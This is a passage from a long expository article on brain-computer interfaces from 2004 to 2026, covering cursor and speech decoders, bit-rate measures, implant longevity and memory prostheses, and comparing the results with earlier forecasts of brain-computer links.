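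The experiment in his arm could not settle this disagreement because it tested a part of the nervous system where engineers know roughly what each fibre does and where a healthy user already has full control. Warwick chose the arm partly because it was safer. In a talk on the implant (Warwick, 2007), he presented the wheelchair test as a way to explore whether similar signals could come directly from a person's brain. By then, researchers were already answering that question in the BrainGate trials with paralyzed people.

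Warwick told Scientific American that he hoped to have a sensor in his own brain by 2015. Charles Higgins, an engineer at the University of Arizona, warned that Warwick might struggle to find a doctor who would operate without a compelling medical reason. By the time he spoke to Live Science, Warwick had retired from upgrading his body, though he did not rule out one more implant. He had expected many people to have brain implants by then and to be communicating by thought, and he called it "really disappointing" that nobody was.

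## Brain implants for movement and speech from 2004 to 2026

In June 2004, Matthew Nagle became the first patient in the BrainGate trial, run by a company that the Brown University neuroscientist John Donoghue had co-founded. Nagle had lost the use of his arms and legs in a stabbing in 2001. A team in Rhode Island put an electrode array into his brain, similar to the array of 100 silicon electrodes that surgeons had put into Kevin Warwick's arm two years earlier.

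Experiments on monkeys had not shown whether neurons would still fire in the patterns of normal movement years after an injury, but Nagle's did. At the first test, that August, a technician asked him to imagine moving his hand to the left, and the cursor moved left. According to MIT Technology Review, he later drew a rough circle, played Pong, changed television channels, and opened and closed a prosthetic hand. He could talk while doing these things. The team published its results in Nature in 2006.

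The device was of little practical use to Nagle. On the day a reporter visited, he could not steer the cursor onto an animated bag of money. Donoghue conceded that it was "not like an able-bodied person controlling a mouse". The equipment was the size of a washing machine, and a technician had to recalibrate it at every session.

### How researchers measure the speed of a cursor

Researchers now compare cursors with a grid test. One square in a grid lights up, and the participant has to move the cursor there and click. The rate in bits per second is:

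B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − W) ÷ t

N is the number of squares, and C and W are the numbers of correct and wrong clicks in t seconds. The formula uses N − 1 because researchers devised it for on-screen keyboards, where one key is used only to delete mistakes.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 2.90 bits per second for Casey Harrell, a BrainGate participant with ALS who has 256 electrodes in his brain. He clicked targets on a 14 by 14 grid, so each correct click was worth log₂(196 − 1), or 7.6 bits. His correct clicks minus his errors averaged about one every 2.6 seconds.

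The grid formula differs from the one the field adopted after its 1999 meeting. The older formula subtracts only the uncertainty that errors leave about what the user wanted. The grid formula subtracts one correct click for every wrong one, as if the user needed another click to undo the mistake. At 60% accuracy on Harrell's grid, the older formula gives 3.6 bits per click and the grid formula gives 1.5.

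The grid test can also produce higher bit rates because researchers choose how many squares to show. Doubling the number adds about one bit to every click, provided the participant can still hit the smaller squares. The systems of 1999 offered between two and a few dozen choices. On a web page with 30 links, a click conveys at most 5 bits, however precisely the user can point. A cursor's bit rate therefore measures how quickly and precisely a user can point, and a user who clicks links or buttons conveys less information.

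Harrell's rate with the implant fell from 2.90 bits per second on the small squares to 1.67 on a grid of 36 large ones. With an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, he was much slower on the small squares (0.80) but faster on the large ones (2.59).

### Cursors as fast as a mouse

In a 2017 study, three people with implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, the last about four times the previous record. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralyzed from the neck down since 2016, received the first implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk as saying that Arbaugh reached one bit per second with only 10% to 15% of his electrodes working, and that this was twice the world record. That rate was about a quarter of the 2017 record.

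Neuralink's later results are much stronger. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant called Nick passed 10 bits per second in his first week, and that the company says able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10. Antipov's *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (2026) reports that Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026. Neuralink's version of the test typically uses a 30-by-30 grid, on which the record would mean about 69 correct clicks a minute after subtracting errors.

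The best of these participants can therefore point as fast as an ordinary mouse user, but not much faster. Nagle could not come close to that speed. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives 17.1 bits per second as the best score at the company, but that is well above the participants' record and presumably came from someone using a hand. Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat the world record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. By late 2026, the best implant score was roughly three times the 2017 figure.

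Some of the recent progress comes from training decoders on more data. Neuralink has collected over 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, explains that much of this data had gone unused because nobody had labelled what the person was trying to do. Neuralink used it to train a model to find patterns in the spikes themselves and convert noisy signals into steadier ones. A decoder built on this model needs fewer labelled examples from the user.

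According to the Russian technology site iXBT, decoders now last for weeks instead of days, and some participants calibrate for ten minutes each week instead of each day. Neuralink also showed a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target, which could save the time a mouse user spends moving the pointer across the screen.

The company still plans to combine recordings from different people to give new patients a decoder that needs little or no calibration. If this works, it would count against Sandberg's view that each brain is organized in its own way.

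Participants also control physical machines. In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant driving an electric wheelchair. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) reports that the implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads and that the company had 21 participants in January 2026. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) cites a social media post that put the number at 26 in June.

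In 2026, China approved an implant from 博睿康 (Neuracle) for people who have lost hand function, while Neuralink's devices were still experimental. Shanghai's drug regulator calls it the first invasive BCI on the market anywhere.

Typing has improved less. In BrainGate's best result, one of two participants reached 110 characters a minute by attempting to type on a standard keyboard layout with the fingers of both hands. That is 22 words a minute, compared with an average of 36 for people typing on phones.

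### How a speech decoder works

The Verge's *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?* describes a field that is turning from cursors to speech. When a person speaks, the motor cortex sends commands to the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. ALS cuts the muscles off from these commands, but the cortex goes on producing them, and electrodes there can record them. Harrell's decoder works as follows:

1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes record from the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Every 20 milliseconds, the computer counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal in the frequency range of spikes. With 256 electrodes, this makes 512 numbers.
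2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the latest numbers into probabilities for 41 possibilities. These are the 39 phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another) of American English, silence, and a blank that stands for no new sound.
3. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that match the likely phonemes and also make probable English. The words appear on a screen as Harrell tries to say them.
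4. When he stops, the computer decodes the whole sentence again, and a large language model ranks the candidates. This typically takes 1.8 seconds.
5. Harrell can correct the sentence, rate it, and have a synthetic voice read it aloud. The voice resembles his own before his illness.

To train the network, Harrell tried to say sentences that the researchers showed him. They knew which phonemes each sentence contained, but he could not pronounce them clearly, so they did not know exactly when he attempted each one. Their training method works out the timing automatically. The network also keeps learning from everyday sentences that Harrell has confirmed as correct.

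When the network cannot distinguish whether Harrell meant "p" or "b", the language model often resolves the ambiguity using the rest of the sentence, much as someone with a cochlear implant uses their knowledge of English to fill in unclear sounds. But this means that mistakes can come out as fluent English. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a listener could not have known from the wording which part was wrong.

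Vocabulary size also affects accuracy. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a review, reports that the first version of Harrell's decoder got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary, and 97.5% with a 125,000-word vocabulary after more training.

The same laboratory, at the University of California, Davis, has also built a decoder that produces sound directly, without choosing words first. It can convey information through tone of voice, which words per minute does not measure. According to Neurotech Reports, a participant with ALS used it to change his intonation and sing simple melodies, with no detectable delay.

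Both decoders translate commands for moving the mouth, so Harrell has to put a concept such as freedom into words before his decoder can detect anything. The decoders therefore cannot settle Dertouzos's dispute with Bradbury about whether a machine could pick up such a concept.

### Two years of speech at home

Harrell received his implant in 2023, at age 45. He could still make sounds, but only people who knew his speech well could interpret it. He communicated at 6.8 words a minute through them and at 6.3 with a mouse he controlled by moving his head.

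Over nearly two years he used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. He kept a full-time job, and to work independently he needed a cursor as well as speech. The electrodes in his speech area provided both. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that he could calibrate the cursor in 40 seconds.

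The decoder was most accurate when he tried to read sentences aloud from the screen, getting more than 99% of the words right at 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, accuracy fell to 96.5% and speed rose to 50 words a minute.

Accuracy in everyday conversation was lower still. The decoder got 53% of sentences exactly right, and Harrell corrected another 13%. He rated 26% as mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. Губайловский, in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*, reports 92% accuracy in ordinary life and 99% in tests. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 92% is the share of sentences that were at least mostly correct.

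Nagle had needed a technician at every session. Harrell's carers set up his system in about 20 minutes, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours without further help. Once the trial's rules allowed this, he used it on 364 of 397 days. But wires still ran through his skin to a cart of computers, so he could not take the system out of the house.

Harrell at first moved the cursor by trying to move his right hand. Later he stopped thinking about movement and relied on what he called "intuition". Johnny Ray had reported a similar change with Kennedy's implant.

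Harrell is only one person, and another patient's electrodes might work less well or for less time. But *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes a woman with late-stage ALS who used a simpler implant at home for about seven years without a major technical failure.

### Imagined speech in Neuralink's VOICE trial

Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, is to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate. In March 2026 the company released a video of Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, speaking through a computer in a copy of his old voice. According to Particle News' *Neuralink shows brain implant turning thought into spoken words for ALS patient*, he trained the decoder by saying sentences aloud, then mouthing them silently, and finally only imagining saying them. At that last stage the system made errors and took a few seconds to respond.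 Quintet (2026), in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*, reports that by September a third participant, Terry, was also communicating with imagined words.

On 28 October Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with errors in 5.8% of words. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the company did not describe the task. People usually do better when they copy sentences than when they choose their own words, so the speed might be lower in conversation.

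The table compares this result with Harrell's. Each row describes one person and a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

| Participant and task | Electrodes | Words a minute | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrell, copying sentences aloud | 256 | 31 | Under 1% |
| Harrell, copying sentences silently | 256 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Harrell, his own words at home | 256 | 56 | Rated by sentence: 53% exactly right |
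| Neuralink participant, first week | 1,024 | 75 | 5.8% |

Accuracy has improved much more than speed since 2023. Huxiu's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) reports that a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute in 2023 with a vocabulary of the same size, but got 23.8% of the words wrong. A team in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute that year, slightly faster than Neuralink's participant.

Decoding imagined speech could help people who find even mouthing words exhausting, but it makes it more important that the decoder distinguish words a person wants to say from words they are only thinking. Shock used to press a button to start and stop decoding. Gubailovsky reports that the system now detects from Shock's brain activity when he wants to speak.

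Other companies are working on the same problem. In September 2026 Paradromics, a company in Texas, announced that a woman with motor neuron disease had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren by phone in her own words. The implant has 421 electrodes, and no wires pass through the skin.

### Comparison with the figures of the 1990s

To compare speech decoders with the 100 bits per second that Vinge thought would help stroke patients, assume five characters per word and 1 bit per character:

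- 75 words a minute × 5 characters = 375 characters a minute
- 375 ÷ 60 = 6.25 characters per second, or about 6 bits per second

This rate is a sixteenth of Vinge's figure, before any deduction for errors. If he counted 8 bits per character, the same speech comes to 50 bits per second, half his figure. The table gives both conversions.

| Output | Bits per second at 1 bit per character | At 8 bits per character |
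|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, 110 characters a minute | 1.8 | 15 |
| Harrell at home, 56 words a minute | 4.7 | 37 |
| Neuralink participant, 75 words a minute | 6.3 | 50 |
| Ordinary speech, 160 words a minute | 13 | 107 |
| Vinge's figure for stroke patients | 100 | 100 |

Vinge was right about the benefit, and patients did not need the full rate to get it. Harrell returned to full-time work at less than half that rate by either count.

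Letters per minute give the fairest comparison with the 1990s, because the formulas for bit rates have changed. Johnny Ray's best was three letters a minute in 1999. Neuralink's participant produced the equivalent of 375, a 125-fold increase over 27 years, or on average about one doubling every four years. Compared with Sutter's patient, who already wrote 10 to 12 words a minute by 1992, the improvement is roughly sevenfold, though that patient's system also relied on eye movements.

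If Kurzweil meant Vinge's 1 million bits per second, his forecast for 2029 required rates to double every 17 months and pass 200,000 bits per second by late 2026. The most favourable figure available, Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second, is about 20,000 times lower. To reach 1 million by the end of 2029, the rate would have to double about every two months.

Speech decoders are unlikely to supply that growth. They detect the words a person is trying to say, so they cannot produce words faster than the person forms them. If people form words at the speed of ordinary speech, the best decoders could roughly double their present rate at most. More electrodes would reduce errors but would not raise that limit.

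Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's implant achieved more than 200 bits per second in a benchmark the company designed. Even at 5 bits per letter, a person would have to write 480 words a minute to communicate at that rate. The figure is best read as the capacity of the device and its decoder, like the 701 bits a minute that Nagel and Spüler obtained with a random flicker. It still suggests that the electrodes are no longer the main limit for users.

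Maguire expected implants to make people interact with computers at least ten times faster by 2021 to 2031. He was right about when patients would be using them but too optimistic about speed, since the fastest users are about as fast as an able-bodied person using a mouse. All these rates are for signals leaving the brain, not entering it.

### Commands to an AI agent

At the end of October 2026, Neuralink showed Shock giving instructions to Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. He imagined saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and a Grok agent took control of his computer and carried it out, in this case opening YouTube. 新智元's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) reports that engineers lived in Shock's home for 72 hours and built eight new features there, including the Grok control and one that let him phone his wife in his synthetic voice.

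新智元 points out that a task may take a paralyzed person dozens or hundreds of cursor movements and clicks, but only one sentence with an agent. At 75 words a minute, an eight-word instruction takes about six seconds and conveys about 40 bits. The agent works out the individual steps, so Shock can do more without additional electrodes.

Grok does not make the link to Shock's brain any faster. It receives a decoded instruction, which could equally have come from a keyboard or microphone, and supplies the extra information needed to complete the task. Someone who can speak could give the same instruction in about half the time without surgery. Shock sees the result on his screen, as any other user would, and gets Grok's information only by reading or hearing it. Chislenko would have called him a fyborg, a person with an external technological extension, even if he used Grok without the implant.

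Arbaugh's implant reads signals from his motor cortex and sends them to a computer. AI helps to decode those signals, but no AI model runs in his brain or adds anything to his thoughts. Some accounts describe the connection as much closer than it is. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Arbaugh, the journalist Ashlee Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain".

In the demonstration, Shock chooses the goal and the computer carries it out, the reverse of Moravec's story, in which a computer chose the chess moves and a monkey made them. Shock stays in charge as long as the computer interprets his instructions correctly. If one word in 17 is wrong and errors are independent, only 62% of eight-word instructions would contain no errors. Many of the errors would be harmless, but an agent that can send messages or spend money would need to show him the instruction and wait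 for his approval before acting on it.

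## The scientific advances the predictions needed

Kenneth Shock's implant carries instructions out of his brain, and everything he gets back arrives through his eyes and ears. A healthy person who can already talk to a computer would need much more than that. The link that Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil imagined would have to reach a very large number of neurons and keep working for decades. It would also have to pick up thoughts the person had not put into words or movements, and put knowledge into the cortex. The brain would have to make sense of a channel it had never had.

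Some of the missing advances are in engineering, where researchers know what they want to build but cannot yet make it small, safe or durable enough. The rest are in neuroscience, and without them even an engineer with an unlimited budget would not know what to build.

### How brain tissue reacts to an electrode

Schwartz and colleagues divide the reaction into two stages. Pushing an electrode into the cortex tears small blood vessels and injures neurons, and immune cells called microglia gather at the wound. This acute reaction begins to subside after a week. When researchers removed an electrode immediately after inserting it, they found little scarring a month later.

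An electrode left in place provokes a chronic reaction that can last for life. Microglia remain on its surface, and support cells called astrocytes form a dense sheath around it. Some nearby neurons die or pull back their fibres. Researchers suspected that the sheath insulates the electrode, although by 2006 nobody had clearly connected the amount of scarring with the loss of signal. Small distances matter because an electrode can distinguish individual neurons only within about 50 micrometres, according to the review *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes*.

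The brain also moves against stiff electrodes. *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles* estimates how much this strains the tissue around each needle of a Utah array. The predicted strain was greatest at the edges and corners. In arrays implanted in people's motor cortex, needles with more predicted strain tended to record weaker spikes. This is a correlation with a computer model's output, but it fits the idea that movement keeps the scarring going.

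Engineers have tried softer materials, coatings that attract neurons, and anti-inflammatory drugs. One drug, dexamethasone, reduced the reaction in rats, but when Schwartz and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that it improved recordings. Neuralink's flexible threads can move with the brain, but they are harder to keep in place, and some of Noland Arbaugh's slipped out of his cortex in the weeks after his operation. Making an electrode that the brain tolerates is an engineering problem that doesn't require a theory of thought.

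### How long implants keep working

Wolpaw, Loeb and colleagues (2006) reported in *BCI Meeting 2005* that many electrodes inside the cortex stopped recording spikes quite early, though some lasted for long periods.

*Neural control of cursor trajectory and click by a human with tetraplegia* (2011) was more encouraging. It describes five consecutive days of tests with a woman paralyzed by a brainstem stroke, 1,000 days after she received a BrainGate array. Spikes still appeared on 41 of the 96 electrodes, and she moved the cursor to the correct target and clicked it 91.3% of the time. About six months after the operation, she had knocked the connector on her skull against her headboard, and the number of working electrodes fell and only partly recovered.

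*Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of data on how long arrays last in people. It covers 20 arrays that surgeons implanted between 2004 and 2019 and researchers followed for up to 7.6 years. On average, 41% of the electrodes detected spikes in the first three months and 34% in the last three. Over half of the arrays kept at least a fifth of their electrodes working through the first three years, compared with fewer than 15% in an earlier study of monkeys.

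Participants stayed in the trials for an average of 2.8 years, so the loss was about 2.5 percentage points a year. If that rate held, the average array would stop picking up signals about 16 years after surgery. The average is a poor guide to any one person, though. Three arrays declined sharply within the first year, one never worked well, probably because its wires were under tension, and two improved with time.

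A working electrode is useful only if a decoder can use its signal. Hahn and colleagues therefore measured the ratio of the part of the decoder's output that pointed at the target to the random part. Of the 14 arrays they could test, 11 kept this ratio above 1, their threshold for meaningful control, for as long as the person took part. The best three peaked above 4.5, compared with 6.29 for people using an ordinary mouse.

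Newer arrays may do better. Card and colleagues found spikes on more than 90% of Casey Harrell's 256 electrodes over 19 months after his operation. But a healthy person who got an implant at 25 would need it to last 50 years or more, or would have to accept further brain surgery. The longest records come from devices with few channels, such as William Dobelle's surface electrodes, which worked for over 20 years.

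The safety record is good for an experimental brain implant. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study* reports 68 adverse events related to the BrainGate device in 14 people who had it for an average of 872 days, or about two events per person per year. Six were serious, but none required removing the device. A paralyzed patient may well accept this rate, but a healthy customer would compare the implant's risks with those of using a phone.

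Surgeons can also implant electrodes without piercing the brain. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* describes five paralyzed people with electrodes on a stent, a mesh tube that sits in a large vein above the motor cortex. Their signals during attempted movement remained distinguishable from those at rest for a year. But the device has only 16 channels, and from inside the vein it records the combined activity of many cells.

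### The growth in recorded neurons

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording used 56 studies, going back to the 1950s, to plot the largest number of neurons anyone had recorded at once. The number had doubled every 7.4 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, recalls that the two expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and judges that they were right.

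Most of the largest recordings now come from Neuropixels, thin silicon needles with contacts along their length. According to The Transmitter's *mini probe records neuronal activity in mouse brain over months*, the second version has more than 5,000 contacts, and researchers can use 384 of them at a time. It recorded for at least eight weeks in 20 of 21 mice and rats.

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Stevenson revised his to 6 years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates 5.2 years for electrodes, using recordings made after 1990. The blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fits a curve in which the doubling time itself shrinks, reaching 3.6 years by 2021. When Stevenson repeated that analysis with slightly different models, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years. The results depend on how much weight the statistical model gives to the few largest recordings.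 *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) notes that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied.

By any of these estimates, electrode recordings have grown more slowly than the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years. Kurzweil's argument depended on brain links keeping pace with computing.

Imaging has advanced much faster, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* puts its doubling time at 1.6 years. Researchers make neurons produce a substance that glows when the cell is active, then film them through a microscope. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) reports a recording of a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex. The glow follows calcium in the cell, which changes too slowly to show exactly when each spike occurred.

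These are animal experiments, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, do not consider optical methods viable in people. They report that Neuropixels probes have recorded at most about 100 neurons at once during human surgery, compared with several thousand for electrodes in animals. No method has yet recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, however small.

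### From a thousand channels to a million

Human implants have followed a similar curve. BrainGate had 96 channels in 2004 and Neuralink had 1,024 in 2024, an increase of 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one about every six years. A million channels would need almost ten more:

log₂(1,000,000 ÷ 1,024) ≈ 9.9 doublings

The date depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Years needed from late 2026 | Date reached |
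|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years (Stevenson and Kording's 2011 estimate) | 73 | About 2100 |
| 6 years (Stevenson's update, and human implants since 2004) | 60 | About 2086 |
| 5.2 years (the 2024 estimate for electrodes) | 52 | About 2078 |
| 3.6 years (the accelerating curve's value in 2021) | 36 | About 2062 |

The blog post projects a million neurons by 2045, starting from recordings in animals and assuming that the acceleration will continue. To reach a million channels in people by the end of 2029, the last year of Kurzweil's forecast, engineers would have to double the number of channels about every four months.

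A large investment could beat these trends, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing what would have to change. Neuralink puts 16 electrodes on each thread, so a million electrodes would take 62,500 threads. With contacts as dense as those on Neuropixels, 200 probes would be enough if engineers could read every contact at once. At Neuralink's present sampling rate, the implant would generate 200 billion bits per second. Even with today's compression, its radio would have to send about a billion bits per second, a thousand times the current rate, without heating the brain.

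Adding channels also brings diminishing returns. Hahn and colleagues found that the quality of cursor decoding rose with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added about the same amount. If that held far beyond the arrays they tested, going from 1,024 channels to a million would improve decoding only about three times as much as going from 96 to 1,024 did.

Controlling a cursor is an undemanding test because it takes only a direction and a click. The better argument for a million channels is that they could cover many parts of the brain and do different things at once, but the benefit would depend on what researchers can read from those parts.

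### Reading a thought before it becomes words

Harrell and Shock use decoders that detect attempted or imagined speech. Dertouzos had doubted that anyone could find where in the brain to connect a chip for a concept such as freedom, and research on single neurons has answered part of his objection.

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported on epilepsy patients who had electrodes deep in the temporal lobe, near the hippocampus. Some of the patients' neurons fired for one person or place. One fired for photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name, so it was responding to the idea of her and not to how a picture looked. In 2010 Moran Cerf's team showed 12 such patients two overlapping pictures and let them bring one into focus by thinking about it. They succeeded in about 70% of attempts, with a handful of neurons controlling the display.

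This was direct control by a concept, but at a very low information rate. For two choices at 70% accuracy, the information transfer formula gives about 0.1 bits per attempt. The researchers found the neurons by showing patients many pictures and seeing which cells responded, so they did not know beforehand which cells would respond to Halle Berry and could offer only the few concepts they happened to find.

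Brain scanning covers far more concepts, but less precisely. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas recorded blood flow in people's brains as they listened to 16 hours of spoken stories, then trained a model to predict the brain's response to any passage. To decode a new story, they used a language model to propose word sequences and kept those whose predicted response best matched the scan. The decoded text often preserved the gist but changed the words. When a listener heard someone say that she did not have a driver's licence yet, the system produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive.

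The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* points out that, with this method, a decoder trained on one person worked badly on another, much as Sandberg would have expected, and that people could defeat it by thinking about something else. The scanner also fills a room, and blood flow takes several seconds to respond to a thought. A more basic limit than these engineering ones is that the system could recognize only meanings that resembled something in the stories it had learned from.

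In 2025 a team at Stanford decoded silent inner speech from electrodes in the motor cortex, with up to 74% accuracy on a large vocabulary. The decoder could sometimes pick up numbers when people silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had asked them to say anything. To protect private thoughts, the team made the decoder wait until the user thought of a passphrase, "chitty chitty bang bang". All this decoding was of thoughts in the form of words. To beat speech, a fast link would have to transmit thoughts that are not yet in words, such as a mathematician's sense, before she can say why, that a proof will fail. Nobody has shown how to find such a thought in a recording.

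### Writing touch into the cortex

Schwartz and colleagues noted in 2006 that touch had no equivalent of the cochlear implant. In 2015, Nathan Copeland, a man with a spinal cord injury, received four electrode arrays in Pittsburgh. Two record from his motor cortex so that he can control a robot arm. The other two stimulate the part of the cortex that receives touch from the hand. When sensors in the robot's fingers detect force, current through these electrodes makes Copeland feel pressure in his own fingers, and a firmer grip produces a stronger sensation.

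Sharlene Flesher and colleagues reported in 2021 that stimulation that let Copeland feel contact roughly halved the median time he needed to pick up an object and move it, from 20.9 seconds to 10.2. The improvement came mostly from grasping, where he no longer had to judge contact by eye. The study had only one participant, but the effect was large, and the comparison was fair because he could do the task with and without the stimulation. In 2025 researchers from the same group of laboratories made people feel edges and movement across the skin by stimulating through several electrodes in a pattern.

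The method works because the touch cortex maps the body, with a separate patch for each finger. Surgeons put the electrodes in the hand area and asked Copeland where he felt each one. Engineers could follow an existing layout, as they did with the cochlear implant, but they have no such layout for facts.

### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

The research that comes closest to writing knowledge into a brain began with Theodore Berger, an engineer at the University of Southern California. He has worked for decades on an implant for the hippocampus, with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler of Wake Forest University in North Carolina. The method has four steps:

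1. While a person performs a memory task, electrodes record spikes in two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. Signals normally pass from CA3 to CA1.
2. A mathematical model learns to predict the CA1 spikes from the CA3 spikes on trials when the person later remembers correctly.
3. In a new trial, the model predicts the pattern that should appear in CA1.
4. The electrodes stimulate CA1 with that pattern while the person is looking at the thing to be remembered.

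In 2018 the team reported the first results in people, from a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for medical reasons. In one test, patients saw an image and picked it out from several others after a short delay. Their performance improved by 37% over baseline, which would take someone from 50 correct answers in 100 to about 69. When they had to recognize photographs after a delay of up to 75 minutes, they improved by 35%.

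In a later version, the team tried to help people remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or tools, by using one fixed stimulation pattern for each category. The results, published in 2024, were much more mixed. In 14 patients, stimulation significantly changed memory in 22% of the combinations of patient and category, and about a third of those changes were for the worse. Patients whose memory was already impaired did better if they received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Memory changed in 38% of their combinations, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

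These experiments strengthened patients' memories of pictures they saw with their own eyes. The prosthesis helped the hippocampus store each picture, but nobody learned anything from the electrodes alone. In 2018, the stimulation pattern came from the patient's own brain activity on successful trials, so the team did not have to know what any spike in it meant.

In 2013 the same researchers went a little further in an experiment on rats. They recorded patterns from trained rats solving a memory task with long delays, and simultaneously used those patterns to stimulate other rats that had never faced the delays. The stimulated rats did better than they would have without the patterns. This is the best evidence that a pattern from one brain can be useful in another, and it counts against Sandberg's emphasis on how much brains differ. But the stimulated rats already knew the rest of the task,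 and the pattern carried a choice between two levers. Copying a pianist's skill, which Jiang considered, would be a far larger step.

Berger's team can measure success, and larger trials could show whether the method helps people with dementia or brain injuries. But no experiment has shown what pattern would add a fact the person has never encountered, or whether a few hundred electrodes in any part of the brain could produce it.

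### Whether an adult brain can absorb a new channel

Vinge thought that a fast additional channel might have to grow with the brain before birth, but that people could learn to use a slow link. Animal experiments support his view of slow links. In 2013 Eric Thomson, Miguel Nicolelis and a colleague gave adult rats an infrared detector, which stimulated the whisker area of the cortex more rapidly as an invisible light grew stronger. After about a month of training, the rats could find the light reliably, and neurons in that area still responded to the whiskers. Rats with four detectors later learned the task in days.

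In 2015 Maria Dadarlat, Joseph O'Doherty and Philip Sabes taught monkeys a more abstract code, using eight electrodes to tell them how far and in which direction to move their hands. The monkeys learned the code, which did not imitate any natural touch, by seeing and feeling the same information together. They could later reach for targets they could not see. They also combined sight and the electrical signals well when both were imprecise.

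The two experiments show that adult animals can learn a new signal even if surgeons don't choose exactly the right neurons. But the rats and monkeys received only a direction or a distance, which a vibrating pad on the skin could also have conveyed. Both experiments also used part of the cortex that normally processes touch. Nobody has yet shown that an animal can take in an additional stream of information comparable to vision without losing any of the abilities it already had.

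Other results indicate that the brain's existing wiring makes some kinds of learning slow. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor with their brain activity, then changed how the decoder translated that activity into movement. The monkeys learned the new rule within hours if it used combinations of neural activity they already produced, but mostly failed if it required combinations their neurons did not normally make. The same laboratories later found that some monkeys could produce new combinations after several days of gradual training.

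In 2023, Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued that scientists have overstated how far an adult's cortex can reorganize. In their view, the famous cases mostly show the brain strengthening abilities it already had, and do not show one area taking over an unrelated job. Consistent with this view, adults who had been deaf since before they learned to speak seldom came to understand speech with a cochlear implant.

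Wolpaw and colleagues called a BCI a wholly new output channel because it takes commands straight from the cortex, while normal commands pass through the spinal cord on their way to the muscles. They thought this might one day let a person act faster or control more things at once. They also worried that a BCI might carry out actions that a person would normally consider and then suppress. Ray and Harrell, who both used BCIs to replace abilities they had lost, came to use their cursors without thinking of a movement, which suggests that people can get used to such a channel.

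The brain's own processing may be a further limit. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, while behaviour, even in experts, reflects about ten. If the brain discards nearly everything it already receives, it would also discard most of what a faster input added. They do not know why conscious thought is so slow, and until someone does, nobody can say whether an implant could get around the bottleneck.

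### Machine learning and missing theory

Decoders have recently improved so quickly that gaps in neuroscience may look unimportant. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* credits machine learning for this progress. Its main example is a paralyzed monkey in Switzerland that walked again in 2016, when a computer translated activity in its motor cortex into stimulation of its spinal cord. The essay says machine learning made this possible, not a better electrode array.

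That is a weak example. The decoder only had to detect when the monkey was trying to lift or put down its foot, which fairly simple statistics could do. The stimulation worked because the researchers had mapped which places on the spinal cord make the leg bend or straighten.

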